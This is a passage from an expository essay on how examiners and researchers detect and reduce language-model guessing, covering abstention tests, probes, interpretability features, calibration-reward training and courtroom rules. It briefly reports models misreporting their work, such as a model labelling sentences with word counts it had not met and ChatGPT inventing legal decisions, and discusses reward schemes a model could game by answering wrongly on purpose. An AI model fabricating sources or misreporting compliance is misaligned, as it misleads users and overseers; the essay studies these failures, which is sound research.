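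Wilcox and colleagues use "false abstention" to mean abstaining when the right answer is available, and "false commitment" to mean picking a wrong answer when the right one is missing. The last column of the table is an estimate based on their published scores.

| Model | Abstained, right answer present | Abstained, right answer removed | Increase (points) | Chose the right answer when present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
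| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 11.1 | about 34% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 10.8 | about 45% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 6.2 | about 40% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 3.9 | about 56% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 2.6 | about 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 2.5 | about 31% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.9 | about 58% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5 | about 52% |

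The average increase was 5.05 points, and only the increases for Astra and Fable 5.1 were statistically significant after correction for testing eight models.

Astra's 63 per cent rate of "false abstention" may reflect honesty rather than a fault, since a model that does not know the answer ought to abstain whether or not the answer is on the list. When the right option was there and Astra did answer, it was right about nine times in ten, far more often than any of the other models.

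The second version of each question, which leaves out the right answer, exposes more ignorance. A model that knew the answer would reject the other four options and abstain. Astra chose the right answer about 34 per cent of the time when it was listed, so removing it should have raised abstention by about 34 points, but abstention rose by only 11. On roughly two-thirds of the questions it would have got right, Astra therefore picked a wrong answer instead of abstaining. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol did so almost every time. These models often seem to choose whichever option fits best, which also produces right answers as long as one is on the list.

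An abstention is weak evidence that the right answer is missing, since Astra was only about 1.2 times as likely to abstain when it was missing as when it was present. False commitment is clear evidence of a mistake and easy to see, but the examiner has to know the answer well enough to remove it and be certain that none of the replacements is true. Here language models wrote the questions and wrong answers and checked them against the papers, but no Arctic scientist reviewed them. If some of the wrong answers were defensible, the tested models did better than their results suggest.

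### Sources, quotations, sums and forecasts

Multiple-choice questions restrict what a model can say. In an open conversation, the examiner can instead ask for something she can check, most obviously a source.

Checking whether a source exists usually takes a minute or two, but it misses most of the failures. When Fan and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.5 search the web for its research answers, 7.0 per cent of its claims had a faulty reference, but 29.5 per cent had no adequate support in the source. The figures for GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search were 6.4 and 51.6 per cent. One claim cited a real paper about the SimpleQA test as saying that the test's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper stresses that the answers should not change over time.

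Somebody has to read the paper to notice that. Two postgraduate students spent around ten hours checking just over 120 claims of this kind, or about five minutes a claim, and still disagreed about 7 per cent of them. Automated checking is far cheaper. The web searches for a comparable batch cost about 11 cents, not counting the language model that read the results.

Demanding a quotation saves some of that time, because the examiner can search the source for the exact words. This demand silenced Dr Ranney. The examiner needs to get a copy of the source from somewhere other than the model, since in the Avianca case ChatGPT supplied text for the decisions it had invented. She should also read the surrounding paragraph, because a genuine quotation may not support the claim.

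Some calculations are much harder to do than to check. Suppose the examiner asks which two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to 8,633. Someone trying the primes in order has to test 24 of them to find one that divides it, but the examiner can confirm 89 × 97 with a single multiplication. Such questions are less useful against a model that calculates well but is ignorant of something else. They also can't test facts that no calculation produces, such as the name of a bridge's architect.

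Asking for predictions can expose ignorance in a wider range of subjects. A programmer can ask what a piece of code will print if she deletes a certain line, then delete it and run the code. A chemist may have to wait a week for the result of an experiment, and an economist a year for an inflation figure. If a yes-or-no outcome is as likely as not, someone who knows nothing predicts it correctly half the time, however well he explains himself. He would get eight such predictions in a row right only about once in 256 attempts. The outcome has to be uncertain, because people can predict an obvious one without knowing the subject.

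### A model as the examiner

This checking takes time, but a second model can do some of it. Cohen and colleagues had one model question another in 2023. *LLM-AS-AN-INTERVIEWER* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea into a general way of testing models, in which the questions change with the answers.

The interviewer, usually GPT-4o, starts by rewriting questions from an existing test, in case the originals were in the training data of the model being tested. If the model gets a question wrong, the interviewer explains the error without giving the answer and lets the model try again. The interviewer then asks follow-up questions, for instance about the reasoning behind an answer or facts the answer left out. Finally, it writes a report on the model's strengths and weaknesses.

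Rewriting the questions had the clearest effect. The researchers deliberately trained one small model, OLMoE, on the questions and answers of a mathematics test. It then scored 84 per cent on the original questions and 8 per cent on the rewritten ones. Versions not trained on the test scored 7 to 10 per cent on the originals and 5 or 6 per cent on the rewritten ones, so nearly all of the 84 per cent came from memorisation.

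The scores after feedback are harder to interpret. GPT-4o's score on the rewritten mathematics questions rose from 44 per cent to 57 per cent after one round of feedback and 64 per cent after two. But the interviewer objected only when it had found an error, so the model did not risk losing a right answer by changing it. If the interviewer had also objected to right answers, a model that gives in easily would have abandoned some of them.

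Follow-up questions revealed more about some models than others. On the mathematics test, GPT-4o answered 99 per cent of follow-ups correctly when it had solved the original problem and 17 per cent when it had not. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 90 and 56 per cent, so a correct follow-up answer was much weaker evidence that it had solved the original problem.

Kim and colleagues report that the interviewer was right only about 90 per cent of the time, and a model cannot reliably mark answers in a subject it does not know. HalluHard's automated judge avoids this problem by checking replies against the cited sources, so it must be able to find and read a source but needs no prior knowledge of the subject.

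### What courts test when they cannot question the witness

Courts have a related problem with evidence from machines. A lawyer can ask a pathologist how she reached her conclusion but learns nothing by questioning a breath-testing device, so American courts have examined the method behind the evidence and how often it is wrong.

US judges can already assess human experts with questions that don't depend on how the expert comes across in the witness box. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court gave them a list of factors for deciding whether scientific testimony is reliable enough for a jury to hear. They can ask whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it.

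Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, applied similar thinking to machines in *Machine Testimony* (2017). She argued that a machine's output can be a claim that the jury has to trust, much as it trusts a witness, and that the claim may be wrong because of how people designed or operated the machine or what they fed into it. Because cross-examination and the oath are little use here, Roth proposed other safeguards, including rules for designing and operating the machine, pretrial access for the other side, and the chance to challenge the machine's credibility with its earlier errors or inconsistent results.

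A proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would apply the existing standards for expert testimony to AI output that a party offers without an expert. The reason, Judge Furman (2026) writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, is that "an AI process cannot be cross-examined." The May 2026 revision of the draft would require the party to show, ordinarily through an expert, that the output rests on sufficient data and a reliable method, reliably applied to the case. In exceptional cases, a judge could accept other proof, such as "convincing validation tests" and studies showing a low error rate.

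The committee's draft note also tells judges to consider whether anyone has validated the system "in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case at hand". This matters in the microbe example because a model's error rate on invented species may not predict its error rate on obscure real ones.

Measuring a low error rate also takes many checks. A system with a true error rate of *p* passes *n* independent tests without a mistake with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 0.05 when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 claims without an error, a court could therefore be reasonably confident only that the rate is below about 1 per cent. At five minutes a claim, those checks would take 25 hours, and somebody would have to repeat them when the developer released a new model.

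Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The draft drew more than 70 written comments, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause*. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to advance it. The committee planned an October symposium on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing the prominent project".

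LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association considers the rule redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis. Others doubt that the problem exists yet. One submission in a hearing packet from the U.S. Courts (2026) described a search of the case law as of January 2026 that found no attempt to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, referring to AI evidence in general, told the committee that parties already present it without experts, especially in criminal cases.

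Some opponents, including WLF in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), fear that the version published for comment would let in more of the unreliable evidence it was meant to keep out. When critics worried that the rule would help parties bring in AI evidence without an expert, Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this," according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The revised draft partly meets the objection by ordinarily requiring an expert, whom the other side can cross-examine. But Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

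## Does a model carry an internal sign that it does not know?

An examiner can judge a language model only by what it writes. Researchers who run a model on their own computers can also record the numbers it computes before it writes anything, and look for a pattern that marks the questions it will get wrong. If such a pattern exists, asking the model whether it knows something might reveal some of the same information, but otherwise it will only produce another fluent answer.

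### Predicting success before answering

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, which develops Claude, trained models to estimate P(IK), short for "I know", the probability that the model knows the answer to a question. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters.

The researchers first had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 of the answers were right, for example, they put the question into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and ten times with the label "I don't know". They then added a small extra output that gives the probability that the model knows the answer, and trained the whole model until this output fitted the labels. The output is based on the question alone, because the model has not yet proposed an answer.

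On new trivia questions the probabilities were well calibrated, and they separated the questions the model usually got right from those it usually got wrong with an AUROC of 0.864 (chance is 0.5). The researchers then tried other tasks, and also trained a version on four tasks instead of one:

| Test | AUROC after training on trivia only | AUROC after training on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
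| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Neither version had trained on the school mathematics problems. Broader training helped on these problems, but the AUROC stayed well below the AUROCs for the four training tasks. Calibration degraded more than the ranking. After training on trivia alone, the model gave low probabilities to nearly all the story questions, whether or not it could complete them.

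The estimates did change sensibly with new information. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model put its chance of knowing at 18 per cent. When the researchers placed a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the figure rose to 78 per cent, although the training had used only questions without accompanying text.

A model could score well without any information about itself by learning which questions are hard for everyone, just as a teacher who has never met a candidate can guess that he will know the capital of France but not the birthplace of a minor sculptor. Kadavath and colleagues tested for this with two models of 12 billion parameters that had trained on different text. Only model A answered 650 of the trivia questions correctly, and only model B answered another 826 correctly. Model A's average estimate of its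 chance of knowing the answer was 46 per cent on the first group and 41 per cent on the second, while model B's was 41 and 48 per cent. Each model therefore had a little information about its own knowledge.

In a second check, each model also learned to predict the other's results. Model B predicted A's successes as well as A did, with an AUROC of 0.863 for both. Model A predicted B's successes slightly less well than B did, with an AUROC of 0.846 against 0.872. Much of what P(IK) measured on trivia was therefore probably general difficulty. An examiner can still use a warning that a question is hard, but it will not reveal a gap specific to one model.

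### When a name is familiar but the facts are missing

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for an internal sign of not knowing in models that had not been trained to predict their own success. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes thousands of numbers, called activations. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a program that rewrites these numbers as a combination of a few "features" from a large stock. Many of these features each respond to one recognisable thing.

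They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature, the researchers subtracted the share of unknown names that activated it from the share of known names that did. Across all four kinds of name, one feature was active almost only on known ones, such as Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*. Another responded to unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

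To find out whether the model uses these features, the researchers altered them while it read 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model decline almost every question. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline far fewer than usual. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case the model made up an answer to a question it had previously declined, about a non-existent basketball player called Wilson Brown.

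The researchers strengthened the features by an amount about twice the size of the activations, so these results show what a feature can do, but not how much it normally does. The removal is better evidence that the model relies on the "unknown" feature. All the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The "unknown" feature also affects whether the model retrieves a fact. Later parts of the model normally draw facts from the name, but strengthening this feature makes them attend to the name less, even when it is a famous one. Ferrando and colleagues found both features in the version of Gemma that had only been pretrained. Pretraining therefore leads a model to invent birthdays but also teaches it to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and later training can use that distinction to make the model decline to answer.

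Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A "can't answer" response is on by default, and a feature for known names switches it off. Michael Jordan's name activates that feature, so the model can answer that he plays basketball. The name of an unknown person, Michael Batkin, does not activate it, so the model replies that it lacks the information. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model answered quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

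The same thing can happen without interference when the model recognises a name but has no further facts about the person. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. His name had weakly activated some of the features for known names, and these suppressed the "can't answer" response. The model then had to name something, and a famous paper from Karpathy's field was a likely continuation. When the researchers suppressed the features for known names strongly enough, the model declined instead. It also declined without interference when they asked about a less well-known researcher.

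This could explain why the models that Fan and colleagues tested declined questions about invented paintings but guessed about real, obscure ones such as "Surface 6". However, nobody has traced those guesses, and Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts. If the explanation holds more widely, it would make probing less effective. An examiner who starts with a famous bridge and asks for increasingly obscure details keeps a familiar name in every question, which may suppress the model's default refusal even when it doesn't know the answer.

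A model can also react to things other than a name. In a small Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found another feature that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUROC of 0.732. They had excluded every question the model declined, so the feature gave some warning of errors when the model did answer. The feature also responds to sentences such as a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation".

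### Reading the activations with a probe

A linear probe looks for such a warning in all of a layer's activations at once. ("Probe" here does not refer to questioning the model.) In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) built a linear probe for each of six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

They asked a model thousands of trivia questions and recorded its activations after the last word of each question, before it had written anything. They averaged the activations for the questions it went on to get right, and separately for those it got wrong. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a direction, *w*. If *μ* is the midpoint between the two averages, a new question with activations *h* gets the score

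score = (*h* − *μ*) · *w* / ‖*w*‖

and a higher score predicts a right answer. Suppose there were only two activations, averaging (5, 3) for right answers and (1, 0) for wrong ones. Then *w* is (4, 3), which has a length of 5, and *μ* is (3, 1.5). A new question with activations (4, 4) scores (1 × 4 + 2.5 × 3)/5 = 2.3, on the side of the right answers.

The researchers then tried the trivia probe on other subjects. They compared it with asking the model for a percentage, and with a program trained on the same trivia results that saw only the text of the questions. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

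| Questions | Probe | Model's stated confidence | Program that read only the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.50–0.76 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.50–0.67 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.50–0.91 | 0.34–0.53 |
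| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On trivia, the program that read only the question beat the probe for five of the six models, so general difficulty could again explain much of the probe's success. On most of the other subjects, the program did worse than the probe, which still performed fairly well. This is better evidence that the activations contain information about the particular model.

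The probe was nearly useless on the school mathematics problems, whose solutions take several steps. This may be because the activations before the first step cannot reflect a mistake the model has not yet made. The probe also gave high scores to some near misses. Mistral 7B put A. A. Milne's birth in 1892, ten years late, and this was among the model's highest-scoring wrong answers. The probe gave its lowest scores to questions that a model answered with "I don't know."

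Other studies report higher figures, but some of them come from flawed tests. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, examined 22 detection methods, twelve open models and six question sets. Four of the sets put a correct answer and a hallucinated one into the same prompt. A program that compared only the wording of the answers, with no access to any model, reached an AUROC of 0.98 on one of these four. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that true and hallucinated answers separate cleanly in the middle and later layers of three small models, but two of its four question sets are among those with this flaw.

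The other two sets in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's comparison used answers that models had written freely. On HaluBench, trained probes scored about 0.91, though they had learned from other questions in the same set. On RAGTruth, which tests whether a reply is faithful to passages in the prompt, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57, no better than guessing. Signs that a model's memory lacks a fact apparently do not help detect when the model misreads its prompt. Tan and colleagues found that probes also do worse on self-consistent errors.

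A probe that reads a finished answer may also succeed without detecting self-knowledge. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports detecting hallucinations from the activations of an observer, a second model that reads the answer. If that works, a successful probe may have detected only that the answer conflicts with what models in general have learned. The method could still help an examiner, who could run an open-weight observer on the transcript of a model whose activations she cannot see.

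### What an examiner can get by asking

Most examiners will have only the conversation, so they have to ask the model how confident it is. In the tests by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, the models' stated confidence carried little of the information that the probe detected. On trivia, Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence scored 0.502, about the same as chance, while the probe scored 0.804. The clearest exception was Llama 3.3 70B on simple arithmetic, where stated confidence scored 0.913 and the probe scored 0.835.

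Ferrando and colleagues also asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made "yes" less likely for known names, so the internal sign has some influence on what the model writes about its knowledge.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) tested three more capable models, which newer versions have since replaced. They asked each model a trivia question in one session and asked whether it knew the answer in a separate session. Their main measure is *d*′, as in the over-claiming test, but here a hit is a "yes" on a question the model gets right, and a false alarm is a "yes" on one it gets wrong. The false-alarm rates in the last column follow from their other figures.

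| Model | *d*′ | Right overall | Right when it said "yes" | Right when it said "no" | Said "yes" when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 0.94 | 85% | 88% | 54% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.68 | 93% | 93% | 77% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.95 | 93% | 96% | 82% | 53% |

A "yes" from any of these models added very little information about whether its answer was right. GPT 5.2 was right 85 per cent of the time overall and 88 per cent when it claimed to know. Gemini 3 Flash claimed to know 96 per cent of the answers and got 93 per cent right, but its claims would have matched its accuracy about as well if it had said "yes" to everything.

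A "no" was more informative, although the models still got most of the questions to which they said "no" right. GPT 5.2 was about five times as likely to say "no" to a question it got wrong as to one it got right. If that ratio held on harder questions, half of which it could answer, a "no" would lower the chance of a right answer from 50 to about 17 per cent, while a "yes" would raise it only to about 55 per cent.

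The examiner should therefore take a "no" seriously and keep checking after a "yes". She should also ask in a fresh session, because small models that gave false answers under pressure still reported high confidence in them. She can first test the question on facts she already knows, to find out how often this model says "yes" when it is wrong.

Repeating the question may reveal a little more. For small open models, Park and colleagues also computed a finer measure of confidence, *P*(yes)/(*P*(yes) + *P*(no)), from the probabilities the model gives to the two words. An examiner usually cannot see those probabilities, but she can ask the same question in several fresh sessions. If the model says "yes" in six and "no" in four, she has a warning that she would probably have missed by asking once.

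## Can training make a model stop where its knowledge stops?

A model's activations often contain some sign that it is about to answer incorrectly, but that sign may have little effect on what it writes. Developers can try to strengthen the effect through training. Ordinary grading encourages guessing, because a guess may earn a point and "I don't know" never does, so researchers have tried changing the rewards.

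### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues suggest adding an instruction to each question: answer only if you are more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so below that level the model does better to abstain.

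At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3.) A model with a 50 per cent chance of being right would score 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 point on average by answering, so it should abstain. With an 80 per cent chance, it would gain 0.2 points on average by answering. If the threshold rose to 0.9, a wrong answer would lose 9 points, and a model with the same 80 per cent chance would lose a point on average.

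Some exams for people have also penalized wrong answers, including earlier versions of the American SAT and Indian entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues add that, for models, the question should state the confidence threshold for answering. If the penalty is secret, a cautious model scores better when it is high and a bold one scores better when it is low, so no model is best in general. If the question states the threshold, the same model can adapt to each case. An examiner could then ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the wrong answers disappear as the threshold rises.

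### Right, wrong or "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues proposed this scoring for tests, but developers can also use it in reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the scheme above with a threshold of 0.5.

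The training method samples several replies to the same question and favours those that score above the group's average. Suppose a model writes two replies to a question it cannot answer, a false date and "I don't know". If everything except a right answer scores −1, both replies get the same score and the model learns nothing from comparing them. With the three-way reward, the false date scores −1 and "I don't know" scores 0, so abstaining becomes more likely. If the two replies are instead a right answer and an abstention, the abstention scores below the average and becomes less likely. This should concentrate abstentions on questions where the model's attempts are all wrong.

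Wei and colleagues also tried other scores for abstaining. If an abstention earns *a* points, answering has the higher expected score only when *p* is above (1 + *a*)/2, so a higher reward for abstaining works like a higher threshold. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's results on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when it could consult retrieved documents. Before this training, it got 48.8 per cent right and 43.5 per cent wrong.

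| Points for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the score for abstaining from −1 to 0 halved the wrong answers and reduced right answers by 3.7 points. Raising it again to 0.5 was a worse trade-off, since it reduced wrong answers by 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1 points.

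The model also abstained mostly where it should have. On a set of hard questions that almost no version of the model could answer, the version trained with the three-way reward abstained 84.5 per cent of the time, while the version that received −1 for abstaining got nearly all of them wrong. The results were a little less favourable without documents. Averaged over four sets of questions, Llama's wrong answers fell from 53.1 to 20.5 per cent with almost no drop in right answers, but Qwen2.5 7B's right answers fell from 22.7 to 18.6 per cent.

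### Can one model follow any threshold?

A fixed penalty teaches a model one level of caution, but a doctor may want more caution than someone writing a pub quiz. An earlier attempt to train one model for all confidence thresholds failed because the model behaved much the same whatever threshold the prompt stated. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) traces the failure to a detail of the training method.

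The method subtracts the group's average from each score, then divides the result by the spread of scores in the group. Suppose half the replies to a question are wrong and half abstain. Wrong replies score −1 at a threshold of 0.5 and −9 at a threshold of 0.9, while abstentions score 0 at both. After the subtraction and division, wrong replies score −1 and abstentions +1 at either threshold, so the size of the penalty makes no difference. It can make a difference only in groups that contain right, wrong and abstaining replies, and these were rare.

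He and colleagues therefore left out the division. Without it, the penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1, so a few heavily penalized mistakes can dominate the training. To prevent this, they gradually scaled down all the scores at high thresholds, which does not change when answering has a better expected score than not answering.

As the threshold stated in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the trained 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19 per cent of questions to about 49 per cent. The accuracy of its remaining answers rose from about 68 to 81 per cent, still short of the 90 per cent the prompt asked for.

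The method did much worse on obscure facts. On a version of SimpleQA, the accuracy of a larger model's answers fell short of the requested level by 37 percentage points on average. This implies that only about 9 per cent of the answers it gave were right, compared with 8.3 per cent when it had to answer every question. The model had learned to abstain on many of these questions but had barely learned to pick out the ones it could not answer. He and colleagues note that errors on such tests more often come from missing facts. An examiner's follow-up questions lead to this kind of fact.

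A more drastic approach is to stop the model from memorising facts at all. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names in the pretraining text with placeholders such as PERSON184, so that a model could learn how language works without learning much about particular people. The models were small and could answer almost nothing from memory. But when answering from retrieved Wikipedia passages, one of them scored 44.9 per cent on a set of real search questions, compared with 35.7 per cent for a model with ordinary pretraining. It abstained on 19 per cent of the questions, compared with 11 per cent for the ordinary model. The approach therefore suits only a model that always has documents to hand.

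### Scoring the stated confidence

Instead of making a model choose between answering and abstaining, a developer can have it state how confident it is and score that number. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence *c* between 0 and 1, and earns

reward = *r* − (*c* − *r*)²

where *r* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with a stated confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. If the model had put its confidence in the wrong answer at 0.1, it would have lost only 0.01.

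The model gains nothing by giving answers it knows are wrong and stating a confidence of zero. If *p* is the true chance that an answer is right and *c* is the stated confidence, the average reward is *p*² − (*c* − *p*)². This is highest when *c* equals *p*, which leaves *p*², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately. A deliberately wrong answer earns at most 0, less than an honest attempt with any chance of success.

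Some other ways of scoring confidence do reward a model for being wrong on purpose. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that has an even chance of being right, stated with a confidence of 0.5, scores 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, scores 0, which is higher.

Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model on questions that require facts from several passages, after removing some of the passages. They measured calibration by sorting the answers into ten groups by stated confidence, comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were correct, and averaging the gaps. The average gap was 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 with RLCR, with almost the same accuracy (63.0 and 62.1 per cent). On six other sets of questions the gap fell from 0.46 to 0.21, so stated confidence on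 unfamiliar material was still off by about 21 percentage points on average.

This helps an examiner even though the model still answers every question, because she can treat a low confidence score as if the model had not answered. She has to choose the cutoff and ask about subjects close enough to those in the training for the score to be reliable.

### Matching "do you know this?" to the answers

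Park and colleagues also turned their two-session test of self-knowledge into a way of training small open models. Their method is ESMA, short for Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment. It rewards each pair of replies as follows:

| | Says it knows | Says it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 2 | 1 |
| Answers wrongly | 0 | 1 |

If the reward had depended only on whether the two replies matched, a model could have got full marks by answering every question wrongly and saying "no" each time. Under this table, that policy scores 1 point a question, while answering correctly and saying "yes" scores 2. If the chance of a right answer is *p*, saying "yes" scores 2*p* on average and saying "no" scores 1, so "yes" scores higher on average only when *p* is above 50 per cent.

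Park and colleagues made many copies of the model with small random changes, scored each copy, moved the original towards the changes that had scored well, and then repeated the process. They used this method instead of the usual one, which works out how each parameter should change, because the reward depends on two separate sessions.

The measure *d*′ shows how well a "yes" separates right answers from wrong ones. Across five models, it rose from a range of 0.04 to 0.64 to a range of 0.89 to 1.02. Qwen2.5 3B scored highest, rising from 0.29 to 1.02. That is slightly above the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT 5.2, although those two models answer far more of the questions correctly.

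A model with a *d*′ of 1 still often misjudges what it knows. The trained Qwen model was right 70 per cent of the time when it said it knew the answer and 31 per cent of the time when it said it did not. It also claimed to know the answer to about 31 per cent of the questions it got wrong.

The improvement seems to go beyond learning which trivia questions are hard. In one check, Park and colleagues taught a model some made-up facts before training it with ESMA on ordinary trivia. The model became better at reporting which of the made-up facts it had learned, though the ESMA training had included no questions about them.

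### Rewarding a separate report

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking that rewards honesty separately from everything else. After the model replies, a further message asks for a "confession" that lists the instructions the reply should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties. A separate program scores the confession for honesty and completeness. That score never affects the reward for the original reply, so admitting a fault carries no penalty.

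In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after the sentences whether or not the counts were right. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests that OpenAI designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of all cases on average, counting those in which it followed its instructions. If it had broken instructions in a fifth of the cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to about 22 per cent of its violations.

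OpenAI thinks the method works because telling the truth is generally easier than inventing an account that can get past the judge. Examiners make much the same assumption about people. However, almost all of the missed violations occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its own mistake. Confessions are therefore better at exposing shortcuts than ignorance. A model would not confess to an error it had not detected, just as Collins could not have confessed that his account of underground detectors was outdated, because he sincerely believed it.

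### How often current models guess

The clearest picture of the models people use comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in subjects such as law, health and software, run by an independent testing company. Its hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

so it leaves out every question the model got right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, had a rate of 4 per cent. It gave a false answer to only about one in twenty-five of the questions it did not get right, so the idea that language models always have an answer ready is out of date for this model. The highest accuracy, 79 per cent, belonged to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed far more than Gemini 4 Carbon, with a rate of 59 per cent at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis's November 2026 announcement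 *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

A model can easily be highly accurate and still guess often when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67. It got about 79 per cent of the questions right, so about 12 per cent of its answers were wrong and the other 9 per cent or so were partial answers or abstentions. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21 per cent of questions it did not get right, was therefore about 57 per cent, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's. Even so, it would give a false answer to a random question from the test only about one time in eight.

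The hallucination rate can be high even for a model that perfectly estimates its chance of being right. Suppose that chance is 90 per cent on every question. The model should then answer every question to maximise its expected net score. Out of a hundred questions, it would get ten wrong and abstain on none, so its hallucination rate would be 100 per cent.

A person who wants facts should therefore care most about the share of all answers that are wrong. An examiner has more reason to care about the hallucination rate, because she deliberately moves towards questions the model cannot answer. Even a rate of 59 per cent would help her if it held throughout a viva. If each answer were independent of the others, a model would give false answers to three such questions in a row only about 21 per cent of the time, so she would usually get at least one partial answer or abstention.

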